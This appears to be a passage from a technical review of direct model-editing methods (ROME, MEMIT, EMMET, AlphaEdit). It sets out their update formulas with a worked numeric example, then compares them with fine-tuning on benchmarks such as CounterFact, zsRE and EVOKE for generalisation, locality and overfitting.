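So the edit changes the layer's output for every key by some multiple of the same residual. As Bau and colleagues pointed out, the direction C⁻¹k* depends only on the edited key and the key statistics. The edit therefore affects other keys in the same proportions whether the new answer for Curie is medicine or music. The edit is exact only for the averaged key, k*. In a particular sentence, the key at "Curie" will differ a little from k*, so the layer will return only approximately the target value.

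The derivation doesn't require an MLP, or even a transformer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a language model without attention or MLP layers. Each Mamba block contains three projection matrices, and ROME achieved high scores when editing any one of them across a range of early and middle layers.

### Gradient descent with the same key

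How different is this from fine-tuning? To isolate the role of C, suppose gradient descent gets the same key and the same target value, and minimises ½‖Wk* − v*‖². With only one key, the total change is a single write, u k*ᵀ. When training has converged, the layer returns v*, which means that u (k*ᵀk*) = v* − Wk*. The change is therefore

ΔW = (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

This is ROME's formula with C replaced by the identity matrix. The same formula holds for any other loss that depends on the weights only through Wk*, including the loss on the target answer, but with v* replaced by the output that training reaches.

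The identity matrix would be the correct C if the layer's usual keys were spread evenly in all directions. Gradient descent thus makes the edit that would be best for a layer whose keys have no pattern at all. (Real fine-tuning departs further from ROME, since it writes at several positions at once and usually uses Adam.)

Some descriptions of ROME leave out C. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026), which tests a later direct-editing method, gives ROME's update without C and says it has no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts. That is true of the shortened formula, but the published method uses C to preserve them.

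### A worked example

A small example shows what C does. Suppose that keys have only two entries and the layer has a single output, so that its weights are just two numbers. The layer has seen three keys:

- the edited key (1, 0), once;
- a neighbour (0.8, 0.6), nine times;
- a rare key (0, 1), once.

The edit should raise the output by 1 for the edited key. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by (1, 0), a multiple of the edited key. The neighbour's output then rises by 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, almost as much as the edited key's, while the rare key's output doesn't change.

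For the direct edit, we first add up the outer products of all eleven sightings:

C = [[6.76, 4.32], [4.32, 4.24]]

The determinant of C is 10, and C⁻¹k* = (0.424, −0.432). Dividing by k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 0.424 gives an update of about (1, −1.02). The neighbour's output now rises by only 0.8 − 0.61 = 0.19, but the rare key's output falls by 1.02.

| | Gradient update (1, 0) | Direct update (1, −1.02) |
|---|---|---|
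| Norm of the weight change | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Change at the edited key | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Change at the neighbour (seen nine times) | +0.80 | +0.19 |
| Change at the rare key (seen once) | 0.00 | −1.02 |
| Squared change, summed over the ten sightings of other keys | 5.76 | 1.36 |

The direct update is 43% larger than the gradient update, but it does about a quarter as much damage when we count each key as often as it reaches the layer. It does less damage because it adds a negative second weight, which cancels most of the rise in the neighbour's output. The rare key's only nonzero entry is the second, so nothing offsets the negative weight's effect on it.

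Of all the weight changes that turn Wk* into v*, the gradient update has the smallest norm, and the direct update has the smallest effect on the usual keys. The two updates are the same only if C leaves the direction of k* unchanged. Limiting the size of the weight change, as norm-bounded fine-tuning does, therefore favours the gradient update, which is the wrong one in this example.

### Which keys the covariance protects

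The numbers in the example depend heavily on how often the other keys appear. If the rare key had also appeared nine times, the direct update would be about (1, −0.35), which would lower the rare key's output by only 0.35 but raise the neighbour's by 0.59. The edited key's own frequency makes no difference, because extra appearances change only the length of C⁻¹k*, and the denominator cancels that change.

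So choosing the text for estimating C also means choosing what to protect. Nobody knows which keys a model stored during training, so Meng and colleagues ran Wikipedia articles through the model and collected 100,000 keys. They included every token, not just the names of subjects. C needs to be estimated only once for each layer, and every later edit can reuse it. The sample is large enough for C to have an inverse, which Gupta and colleagues note requires at least 6,400 independent keys in GPT-2 XL.

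A sample like this is mostly ordinary words. A particular physicist may appear in it a few times or not at all, so C limits the edit's effect on Robert Millikan only to the extent that his key resembles keys that are common in Wikipedia. If the features his key shares with Curie's are mostly ones that few other keys have, they will contribute little to C, and his key will be more like the rare key in the example than the neighbour's. We can't tell from the algebra which case holds in a real model, but CounterFact includes neighbouring subjects that test this.

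C also gives equal weight to output changes of the same size, whatever their direction, although a change in one direction may affect later layers while a change in another does not.

### MEMIT and EMMET: many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) found in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* that when ROME was applied repeatedly to GPT-J, it worked well for up to 10 edits but had begun to degrade by 32. Their alternative, MEMIT, inserts thousands of facts together. MEMIT is still a standard choice. For example, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses it as the representative direct edit.

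MEMIT drops the requirement that the layer return each target value exactly. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) gives the reason: thousands of exact requirements would probably conflict with each other or badly damage the model. MEMIT instead adds the errors on the new facts to the errors on the old ones and minimises the total:

minimise ‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

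K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values, and K₁ and V₁ the new ones. The normal equation again gives a closed form:

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

R contains the residuals of all the new facts. C₀ is the key covariance again, estimated as λ times the average of kkᵀ over sampled text. The scale of C cancels out in ROME, but it matters here because λ sets how heavily the old facts weigh against the new ones. λ acts like the number of old pairs in the memory, and a typical value is 15,000.

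With a single new fact, the formula reduces to

ΔW = (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀC₀⁻¹ / (1 + q), where q = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*

This update has the same direction as ROME's but is only q/(1 + q) times as large. In the worked example, with C₀ = C, q is 0.424, and the output at the edited key rises by 0.30 instead of 1. If the old keys had a tenth of that weight, the output would rise by 0.81.

Gupta and colleagues tested how much this softness matters. They made 1,000 CounterFact edits one at a time with each of two methods, MEMIT and a more stable version of ROME, changing a single layer. In GPT-2 XL the scores were nearly identical, with 97.9% generalisation for both and locality of 75.3% for ROME and 75.2% for MEMIT. In Llama 2 7B, MEMIT generalised less well than ROME (91.7% against 96.7%) but had somewhat better locality (82.8% against 80.8%). This is consistent with MEMIT stopping noticeably short of the target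 value in that model.

The same paper introduces EMMET, which extends ROME's exact requirement to a whole batch of facts:

ΔW = R (K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁)⁻¹ K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹

For one fact this is ROME. For many facts it requires inverting the matrix K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁, which is numerically unstable when some of the new keys are nearly alike. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a small multiple of the identity, αI with α = 0.1, before inverting it. This addition undoes the exactness. A line of matrix algebra turns the modified formula into

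ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (αC₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

which is MEMIT's formula with α as the weight on the old keys. It is thus no surprise that EMMET performed much like MEMIT in batches of up to 10,000 facts. An exact solution would not normally exist for a batch that large in GPT-2 XL anyway, because a layer whose keys have 6,400 entries can't meet 10,000 independent requirements.

### Spreading an edit over several layers

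MEMIT also divides each edit among several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. Meng and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues' work on constrained fine-tuning, which had suggested that smaller weight changes are more robust. The procedure has two stages:

1. For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector z that makes the target answer probable when it replaces the model's running vector h at the subject's last token, just after the final layer of the range.
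2. Starting from the lowest layer, the program computes the remaining gap z − h, divides it by the number of layers still to edit (counting the current one), and uses the MEMIT formula to write that share into the layer. It then runs the model again, because each change alters the keys that later layers receive.

In GPT-J, the method computes the first edited layer's update to close a sixth of the gap, the next layer's to close a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last layer's, which is meant to close all that is left. If every update closes its intended fraction, each layer contributes an equal share.

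The first stage takes much of the time because it needs a separate search for each fact, and the original program ran these searches one after another. Inserting 10,000 facts into GPT-J took 7.4 hours, compared with about 29 minutes for fine-tuning. Since the searches don't depend on each other, many could run at once.

Spreading an edit across several layers helps mainly with large batches of facts. When Gupta and colleagues restricted MEMIT to one layer, it handled up to 1,024 facts at once in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J, but only 256 in Llama 2 7B. For larger batches, editing several layers worked better than editing one in the two GPT models, but not in Llama 2.

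The equal division is a rule of thumb. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* points out that it gives every layer a target in the same direction and varies only the size. But a vector that represents "medicine" for the layers after layer 8 may not do so for those after layer 3. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, tested this by inserting one layer's share at a time into a running model. The last layer's share raised the target answer's probability by nearly 1, while the first layer's share raised it by less than 0.1.

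Part of that difference is expected, since the first layer receives only a fifth or a sixth of the gap and never had to produce the answer alone. Two other results are stronger evidence. The lower the layer, the less its assigned value resembled the one gradient descent found when it searched for that layer separately. Four direct editing methods also improved by 36% on average in sequential editing tests when Li and colleagues edited only the first and last layers of the range, with a separate search for each.

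### AlphaEdit: keeping away from preserved keys

MEMIT trades off error on the old facts against error on the new ones, so a large enough error on the new facts can outweigh the protection of the old. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead restricts the directions in which the weights may change. If a weight change maps every preserved key to zero, the layer's output for those keys stays exactly the same, however large the change is. Fang and colleagues call the set of such changes the null space of the preserved keys.

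To find the directions along which the preserved keys barely extend, the method takes 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, collects their keys in a matrix K₀, and computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how much the preserved keys extend along it. The method discards every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01 and builds a projection matrix P from the rest. Multiplying a weight change by P removes the part of the change that lies along the discarded directions. The method computes P once and uses it for all later edits.

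In the example above, the eigenvectors of C are (0.8, 0.6), with an eigenvalue of 10, and (0.6, −0.8), with an eigenvalue of 1. The first is the neighbour's key. If the cutoff lies between 1 and 10, an update can use only the second direction, and the one that raises the edited key's output by 1 is (1, −1.33). It leaves the neighbour's output unchanged but lowers the rare key's output by 1.33, more than ROME's update does. ROME's update would approach this one if the neighbour appeared more and more often in the layer's input.

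AlphaEdit minimises the error on the new facts plus two further terms. One keeps the weight change small, and the other protects the keys of earlier edits, K_p, which matter in sequential editing. The solution is

ΔW = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

For one fact, and with no earlier edits, the methods differ mainly in the matrix that follows k*ᵀ:

| Method | Weight change for one fact, with r = v* − Wk* | Protection for other keys |
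|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent through one key | r k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*) | None beyond being at right angles to k* |
| ROME | r k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) | Stronger for common keys |
| MEMIT, one layer | r k*ᵀC₀⁻¹ / (1 + k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*) | As ROME, but the edit may stop short of v* |
| AlphaEdit | r k*ᵀP / (1 + k*ᵀPk*) | Nearly complete for directions above the cutoff, none below it |

Fang and colleagues prove that the projection leaves the preserved outputs unchanged, but the proof requires eigenvalues of exactly zero. In practice almost none are, so the method treats eigenvalues below a cutoff as zero. The preserved keys therefore still extend slightly into the directions that the edit may use, and a large update can change their outputs. The proof also covers only the sampled keys, which may not include those for the neighbouring subjects in CounterFact.

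The results fit this reading. After 2,000 edits to LLaMA 3 8B, in batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on efficacy and 94.2% on generalisation, while MEMIT scored about 65% on both. AlphaEdit also scored higher on locality, at 67.9% against MEMIT's 51.6%, but the unedited model had scored 89.5%. AlphaEdit therefore changed many answers about neighbouring subjects, even though it leaves the sampled keys almost untouched.

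Suresh and Hariharan reproduced these scores closely, then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance stayed stable up to about 3,000 edits and declined after around 5,000. They suggest that the protection is limited because P comes from one fixed sample of keys. Another possible reason, based on the formula, is that each batch adds its keys to K_p and later edits have to avoid those too, so fewer of the directions that P left open remain free.

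## The first head-to-head comparison: GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

When Meng and colleagues introduced ROME in 2022, they compared it with fine-tuning on the same thousands of edits. Fine-tuning either also changed the model's answers about other subjects or failed on reworded prompts, while ROME largely avoided both problems. This result shaped the debate for years, and later papers reused the settings. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes the same layers in the same way, and *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) still configures its models from the ROME code repository.

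### How the test worked

Meng and colleagues edited 7,500 CounterFact facts in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in GPT-J. Every edit started from the original model, so no model held more than one new fact. They compared ROME mainly with plain fine-tuning and norm-bounded fine-tuning. Both fine-tuning methods trained a single layer's down-projection with Adam until the loss reached 0.03.

To choose the layers and the bounds, they ran a sweep on 50 randomly sampled records, with at most 25 training steps per edit. For plain fine-tuning, they varied only the layer and chose mainly by locality. In GPT-2 XL, layer 1 (counting from 0) did slightly better than layer 0, and in GPT-J, locality had a relative peak at layer 21. For norm-bounded fine-tuning, they varied the layer and tried three bounds, then settled on layer 0 in both models, with a bound ten times tighter in GPT-J.

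The methods differ in more than the formula. In GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning changed one of the first two layers and could write at any token of the prompt, while ROME changed layer 18 and wrote only at the end of the subject's name. The scores compare the methods as a whole, so we can't use them to work out how much of a difference comes from the formula alone.

The table gives the percentage of prompts that passed CounterFact's tests, along with the harmonic mean of the three scores. The 95% confidence intervals are at most ±1 point for GPT-2 XL and ±2 for GPT-J.

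| Model | Edit | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| | Norm-bounded fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| | Norm-bounded fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
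| | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

### The trade-off between rewordings and neighbours

All three methods nearly always succeed on the edit prompt, so efficacy doesn't distinguish them. Plain fine-tuning also carries the new answer over to most reworded prompts, but it badly damages answers about neighbouring subjects, especially in GPT-J. Norm-bounded fine-tuning prevents most of that damage, but the new answer then appears on only about half of the reworded prompts. That figure overstates the effect of the edit, because GPT-2 XL already rated the false answer as more likely than the true one on 24.7% of reworded prompts before any edit. Norm-bounded fine-tuning raised that share by 24 percentage points, plain fine-tuning by 63 and ROME by 72.

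Plain fine-tuning seems to generalise largely by making the new answer more likely for other subjects too. In GPT-J, the new answer beat the old one on 96.6% of the reworded prompts, but also on about 90% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects. A model that gave "medicine" for every scientist would score about the same, so the high generalisation score is weak evidence that the model has learned anything about Pierre Curie in particular. The bound weakens the push towards the new answer everywhere, so the prompt about Millikan keeps its old answer, but so do many of the reworded prompts about Curie.

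Meng and colleagues call the failure on rewordings overfitting and the spread to other subjects underfitting. But in both cases, the new answer depends on the wrong feature of the edit prompt, such as its exact wording or the relation it expresses.

They also measured the gap in probability between the two answers. In unedited GPT-J, the correct answer for a neighbouring subject led the false one by 7.3 percentage points on average. After plain fine-tuning, the false answer led by 50.7 points, so many of these errors were large. In GPT-2 XL, plain fine-tuning gave the false answer a lead of only 6.2 points. On this measure, norm-bounded fine-tuning preserved GPT-J's answers about neighbouring subjects slightly better than ROME did, with the correct answer still leading by 6.8 points compared with 5.2 after a ROME edit.

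ROME's edits also depend to some extent on the wording of the prompt. By the same measure, its target answer in GPT-2 XL led the original by 97.9 points on the edit prompt but by only 62.7 on reworded prompts. ROME's generalisation score is still 96.4% because it counts only how often the target answer leads, and the original answer rarely regained the lead.

Results from two smaller GPT-2 models suggest that norm-bounded fine-tuning moves along the trade-off without escaping it:

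| Model | Parameters | Norm-bounded: generalisation | Norm-bounded: locality | ROME: generalisation | ROME: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 68.5 | 51.3 | 96.4 | 71.8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 63.0 | 61.5 | 96.3 | 73.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48.7 | 70.3 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

With norm-bounded fine-tuning, generalisation falls as locality rises, and the combined score stays between 67 and 71. This could be due as much to how well the chosen bound suits each model as to the model's size. ROME's generalisation stays at 96% throughout, and its locality is only two or three points below that of the unedited models.

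Editing networks show the trade-off too. Meng and colleagues trained two of them, De Cao and colleagues' network and the later MEND, on CounterFact itself. In GPT-2 XL, both scored above 95% on generalisation but below 7% on locality. The trade-off also persists in newer models. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) used a recent fine-tuning recipe to make 3,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3 8B, and the model kept fewer than 2% of its original answers on the locality prompts. The paper's own training objective raised that to 45%, but generalisation fell from 56% to 47%.

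### Why zsRE hid the damage

Meng and colleagues also edited GPT-2 XL with 10,000 zsRE records, where an answer must be the model's first choice to count:

| Edit to GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 21.3 | 24.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.6 | 82.1 | 23.2 |
| Norm-bounded fine-tuning | 92.3 | 47.2 | 23.4 |
| ROME | 99.8 | 88.1 | 24.2 |

All the locality scores are within a point of the unedited model's because zsRE tests locality only on unrelated facts. On this evidence alone, plain fine-tuning would look respectable, since it scores six points below ROME on rewordings and equals it on everything else. After training on zsRE questions, the editing networks beat ROME on rewordings. De Cao and colleagues' network scored 90.0%, and MEND scored 99.3%.

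By contrast, the poor generalisation of norm-bounded fine-tuning is as clear on zsRE as on CounterFact. Because zsRE edits insert true facts, CounterFact's false and improbable answers can't be the only cause.

### What the edited models wrote

The scores compare probabilities, so Meng and colleagues also had the edited models generate text. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Pierre Curie often collaborated with his wife, Marie, on radiation research. They then edited the model to change his area of work to medicine.

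After plain fine-tuning, the model named a new collaborator for Curie, his friend Louis Pasteur, and described Pasteur as a physician. But it also wrote that Robert Millikan's area of work was "the study of the physical and biological aspects of the human mind". The unedited model had called Millikan an astronomer, which was also wrong because he was a physicist, but the edit should not have changed that answer.

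After norm-bounded fine-tuning, the model gave Curie different professions depending on the prompt. In one continuation he worked with other scientists to develop vaccines, and in another, which began "My favorite scientist is", he was again the discoverer of radium. With ROME, the model described him as a collaborator of the physician Joseph Lister, known for inventing the first vaccine, and it still described Millikan as working in astronomy and astrophysics.

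ROME did worse in other samples. One edit stated that a musician, Frank Jakobsen, plays "pastoral", meaning a kind of music. GPT-J then generated text praising him for grazing livestock in pastoral meadows. The edit prompt doesn't show which sense of the word is meant. Plain fine-tuning had similar trouble with this edit, leaving GPT-J just repeating the word.

Meng and colleagues picked these examples, so they illustrate the faults but don't show how common they are. Two automatic scores cover the whole test set. The consistency score compares the words in the generated text with those in Wikipedia articles about subjects that really have the new property. The fluency score measures the variety of word pairs and triples, and falls when a model repeats itself.

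| Edit | GPT-2 XL: consistency | GPT-2 XL: fluency | GPT-J: consistency | GPT-J: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9 | 626.6 | 29.8 | 621.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 40.5 | 607.1 | 24.6 | 387.8 |
| Norm-bounded fine-tuning | 37.4 | 621.4 | 35.5 | 622.8 |
| ROME | 41.9 | 621.9 | 43.0 | 620.1 |

Plain fine-tuning comes close to ROME on consistency in GPT-2 XL, but in GPT-J it does worse than leaving the model unedited, probably because the generated text becomes incoherent. For example, after fine-tuning to make Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, GPT-J wrote the city's name six times in a row when describing where his parents came from.

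### The human ratings

Fifteen volunteers compared passages from three versions of GPT-2 XL: the original, one edited with ROME and one edited with norm-bounded fine-tuning. The passages covered 50 false facts, and the volunteers made 150 comparisons in all. They ranked the passages by how consistent each was with the false fact, and separately by how natural the English was.

The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's passage the more consistent of the two edited ones. They were 1.3 times as likely to rate the passage from norm-bounded fine-tuning the more fluent, although the automatic fluency scores were nearly equal, at 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for norm-bounded fine-tuning.

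One edit made Shanghai the twin city of Tirana, the capital of Albania. ROME's passage about the twin city's people mentioned Shanghai and the Chinese, and all three raters judged it the most consistent. All three also judged the passage from norm-bounded fine-tuning the most fluent, though it never mentioned Shanghai. The difference in fluency may be partly because a model that is barely affected by an edit writes much as it did before.

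The volunteers compared ROME with the method that was worst at carrying a new fact over to other wordings, and did not rate plain fine-tuning. One would therefore expect them to prefer ROME on consistency.

### Editing attention instead

ROME is based on the idea that middle MLP layers recall a fact at the subject's last token, and attention in later layers carries it to the end of the prompt. If so, editing late attention might change what the model writes after one particular prompt without changing the stored fact. Meng and colleagues tested this in an appendix by applying norm-bounded fine-tuning to the attention matrices in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL that determine which earlier tokens each head attends to and what it takes from them. They chose a bound of 0.001 after a search, because a looser one could have raised the success scores merely by increasing spill-over.

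In one example, the edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The model with edited attention completed "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Rome", but when prompted with "What is the Eiffel Tower?", it called the tower a symbol of France. It also placed the Eiffel Tower "right across from the Eiffel Tower". The model edited with ROME called it the symbol of Rome and put it across from St. Peter's Basilica. Meng and colleagues describe the attention edit as regurgitation, meaning the model repeats the memorised statement but doesn't use it elsewhere.

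This fits the paper's account of recall, but the test varied both the location of the edit and the method. It used norm-bounded fine-tuning on attention and ROME on the MLP. Norm-bounded fine-tuning of an MLP layer also fails on about half of the reworded prompts, so the regurgitation may come from the training method as much as from the location. To separate the two effects, one would have to use the same method in both places.

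### How much depends on the fine-tuning recipe

ROME used more information than the methods it was compared with. The fine-tuning baselines trained on a single edit prompt, while ROME's search also used prefixed copies of that prompt and its formula used keys from Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning could also have used extra text, but it didn't in this test.

The norm-bounded baseline was also a reduced version of the original method. Zhu and colleagues had updated every supporting text for each changed fact. In T-REx, one of their two datasets, the training set contained about 38 texts per fact. Some of the trouble with rewordings may therefore come from training on one wording rather than from the bound.

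Later work supports the suspicion that the recipe mattered. Gangadhar and Stratos repeated the single-edit test on GPT-2 XL with a version of fine-tuning that also trained on prefixed copies of the edit prompt and on 15 similar facts. It reached 98.6% efficacy, 87.3% generalisation and 69.0% locality. The combined score was 83.1, which closes about three-quarters of the gap between plain fine-tuning and ROME. (The similar facts give the model direct practice in locality, which ROME doesn't get.)

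*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) also faults the norm-bounded baseline for training only on the prediction at the last prompt token. Fine-tuning one layer of Llama 2 7B with the usual loss outperformed ROME on most of the study's tests. The two losses are identical when the target answer is one token, so the flaw affects the 2022 scores only for longer answers. Yang and colleagues go further and blame flawed implementations for fine-tuning's long reputation as a weak baseline.

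### More facts and other models

The ranking also changes with the number of edits. In their follow-up paper on MEMIT, Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J. When ROME made these edits one by one, it scored 50.2% on efficacy, 50.4% on generalisation and 50.2% on locality. Random guessing would score about 50%, because each test compares the probabilities of two answers.

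Fine-tuning layer 21 on all the facts together, with weight decay to limit forgetting, gave 99.4%, 77.0% and 46.9%. But the fluency score fell from 622.4 to 293.9, and Meng and colleagues describe the result as complete generation failure. Fine-tuning also beat ROME after 10,000 zsRE edits, which they suggest is likely because fine-tuning applied its objective only once. They had presented ROME from the start as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to update facts in bulk.

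GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021. Both are small by current standards, and neither was trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. We also can't tell from the 2022 scores whether the same gap would appear in a model with that training.

Meng and colleagues were also testing their own method on a dataset they had built. The dataset's neighbouring subjects make it a demanding test, but they also suit a method designed to limit spill-over.

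## Why direct edits overfit too

CounterFact tests whether an edit to Pierre Curie's field also changes Robert Millikan's. It doesn't test whether the edit changes other facts about Curie, such as where he was born. Direct edits are especially likely to damage those facts, because they change what the model computes at the end of the subject's name, which appears in nearly every question about the subject. After a ROME edit to one fact about a subject in GPT-J, the model gives the edit's target answer an average probability of 54% on questions about the subject's other facts, where that answer is wrong.

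### The objective that both methods share

In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out that fine-tuning, editing networks and direct edits all minimise the same main loss, −log P(o* | prompt). The methods differ in how they then change the weights.

When ROME's search begins, the trial vector z equals the layer's current output at "Curie". The gradient of the answer loss with respect to z is then the error signal δ at that position, the same vector that fine-tuning would multiply by the key to form its write there. Later steps add similar updates, which sum to the residual, v* − Wk*. A direct edit therefore finds what to write in much the same way as fine-tuning does, and the formula determines only which keys the write affects.

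Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOW-KE*, make this division explicit by factoring the weight change of MEMIT and AlphaEdit:

ΔW = R B

R contains the residuals, one column per fact, and B depends only on the keys and the statistics of the text to preserve. DOW-KE, the paper's own method, uses no target values. It holds B fixed and adjusts R by gradient descent on the answer loss of the whole edited model, which amounts to fine-tuning with a restriction on which keys respond. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, DOW-KE scored 96.6% on generalisation and 78.9% on locality, compared with 94.2% and 67.9% for AlphaEdit and 67.8% and 46.6% for plain fine-tuning. DOW-KE also edits five layers and limits the directions it can write in, so the restriction on keys may not account for the whole difference from plain fine-tuning. Still, gradient descent on the answer loss can evidently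 achieve good locality.

But B can't protect Curie's birthplace. The key at "Curie" is nearly the same whether the prompt is about his field or his birth, so both prompts receive almost the whole residual. To preserve the birthplace, the later layers would have to use the new information only when the prompt is about his field. ROME's search does little to encourage this, since the only other prompt it checks is "Pierre Curie is a".

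### The EVOKE tests

To measure the problem, Zhang and colleagues built EVOKE, a benchmark of 1,489 false edits drawn from existing datasets. One of them moves the origins of Spike Hughes, a musician, from London to Philadelphia. Besides the usual tests of efficacy and generalisation, EVOKE has four tasks in which the target answer is wrong:

- **Same relation, different subject:** "Max Mosley originates from" (London). These are CounterFact's locality prompts.
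- **Same subject, different relation:** "The profession of Spike Hughes is" (musician).
- **Two-step question:** "What famous food is associated with the city where Spike Hughes originates from?" After the edit, the right answer is cheesesteaks.
- **Distraction:** "Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from" (London).

The table gives the average probability, in percent, that GPT-J assigned to the target answer in each task.

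| Edit to GPT-J | Same relation | Same subject | Two-step | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 56.5 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 77.4 |
| Norm-bounded fine-tuning | 1.4 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| ROME | 2.5 | 54.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| MEMIT | 1.0 | 33.5 | 25.8 | 18.3 |

Much of the apparent safety of norm-bounded fine-tuning comes from having changed little, since its edits succeeded on only 45% of reworded prompts. The same-subject result for plain fine-tuning is hard to interpret because the correct answer has an average probability of only 0.4%, yet is reportedly still more probable than the target answer on 61.5% of prompts.

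ROME's averages reflect a shift across many prompts, not a few extreme cases. Before the edit, the correct answer was more likely than the target on 80% of the same-subject prompts, but afterwards this was true of only 7%. On two-step questions, the share fell from 94% to 35%. But ROME also raised the average probability of the correct two-step answer from 5.2% to 18.0%, about twice the 8.9% that fine-tuning reached. So the edited model draws some of the right conclusions from the new fact, but it becomes even more likely to just repeat the fact.

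### Spill-over by subject and by relation

In GPT-J, ROME's edits spread to other questions about the same subject but hardly at all to other subjects, while fine-tuning spreads to both. The contrast is clearer in the two other models that Zhang and colleagues tested. In GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning gave the target answer a probability of 12.0% on prompts about the same relation for other subjects and 2.8% on other prompts about the same subject, while ROME gave it 1.0% and 35.4%. In Llama 2 7B, the figures were 23.1% and 9.7% for fine-tuning, and 2.1% and 21.8% for ROME.

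This is expected, because the two methods can write at different words. Fine-tuning can write at the words that express the relation, which also appear in prompts about Max Mosley. ROME writes only at the name "Spike Hughes". A prompt about Mosley doesn't contain that name, so its keys match the edited key poorly, but a question about Hughes's profession does contain it and triggers the edit.

A two-step question also contains the subject's name. To answer it, the model has to recall "Philadelphia" and then look up the city's food. But the search optimized the target value to make later layers output "Philadelphia" directly, and they may do this before any second step. The distraction prompt is hard for every method because it repeats the whole edited fact, and even the unedited model sometimes copies an answer from the prompt.

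*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* attributes the overfitting to an ambiguity in MEMIT's objective, which fits two rules equally well: the intended one, "change this subject's answer for this relation", and a cruder one, "give the target answer whenever this subject appears". The paper also reports reruns of EVOKE on newer models, which all showed the same pattern. The next table gives the percentage of prompts on which the target answer wrongly beat the correct one.

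| Edit | Llama 3.1 8B: same subject | Llama 3.1 8B: same relation | Mistral 7B: same subject | Mistral 7B: same relation | Qwen3.5 9B: same subject | Qwen3.5 9B: same relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.2 | 92.2 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 91.7 | 93.1 |
| ROME | 57.4 | 15.5 | 50.9 | 19.4 | 67.3 | 18.4 |
| MEMIT | 72.9 | 18.3 | 70.3 | 21.2 | 75.3 | 18.6 |

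ROME led the 2022 comparison on CounterFact, which measures locality only on prompts with the same relation, where ROME does well. These results imply that ROME's locality score would have been much lower if it had included other facts about the edited subject. That broader score would probably still have favoured ROME over plain fine-tuning, which does worse on both kinds of prompt in all three newer models.

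### Bounds, batches and extra examples

Zhang and colleagues tried several standard remedies for overfitting. They first varied the bound in norm-bounded fine-tuning. Loosening the bound improved the score on reworded prompts but increased overfitting, which was severe once the bound was loose enough for a satisfactory score.

Inserting many facts at once with MEMIT had little effect on overfitting. A larger batch adds more facts but not more examples of each one. Spreading MEMIT's edit over more layers reduced overfitting somewhat, with slightly worse results on reworded prompts. Using more layers might explain why MEMIT overfits less than ROME in GPT-J. But in Llama 2 7B, MEMIT gave the target answer a probability of 39.1% on same-subject prompts, well above ROME's 21.8%, so other settings must also matter.

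They then changed the examples that MEMIT uses to search for a target value. Replacing the usual prefixed copies of the edit prompt with paraphrases improved the score on reworded prompts but made every other score worse. Paraphrases push the search toward a value that produces the answer however the prompt is worded, but they include no case where the subject appears and the answer should be different.

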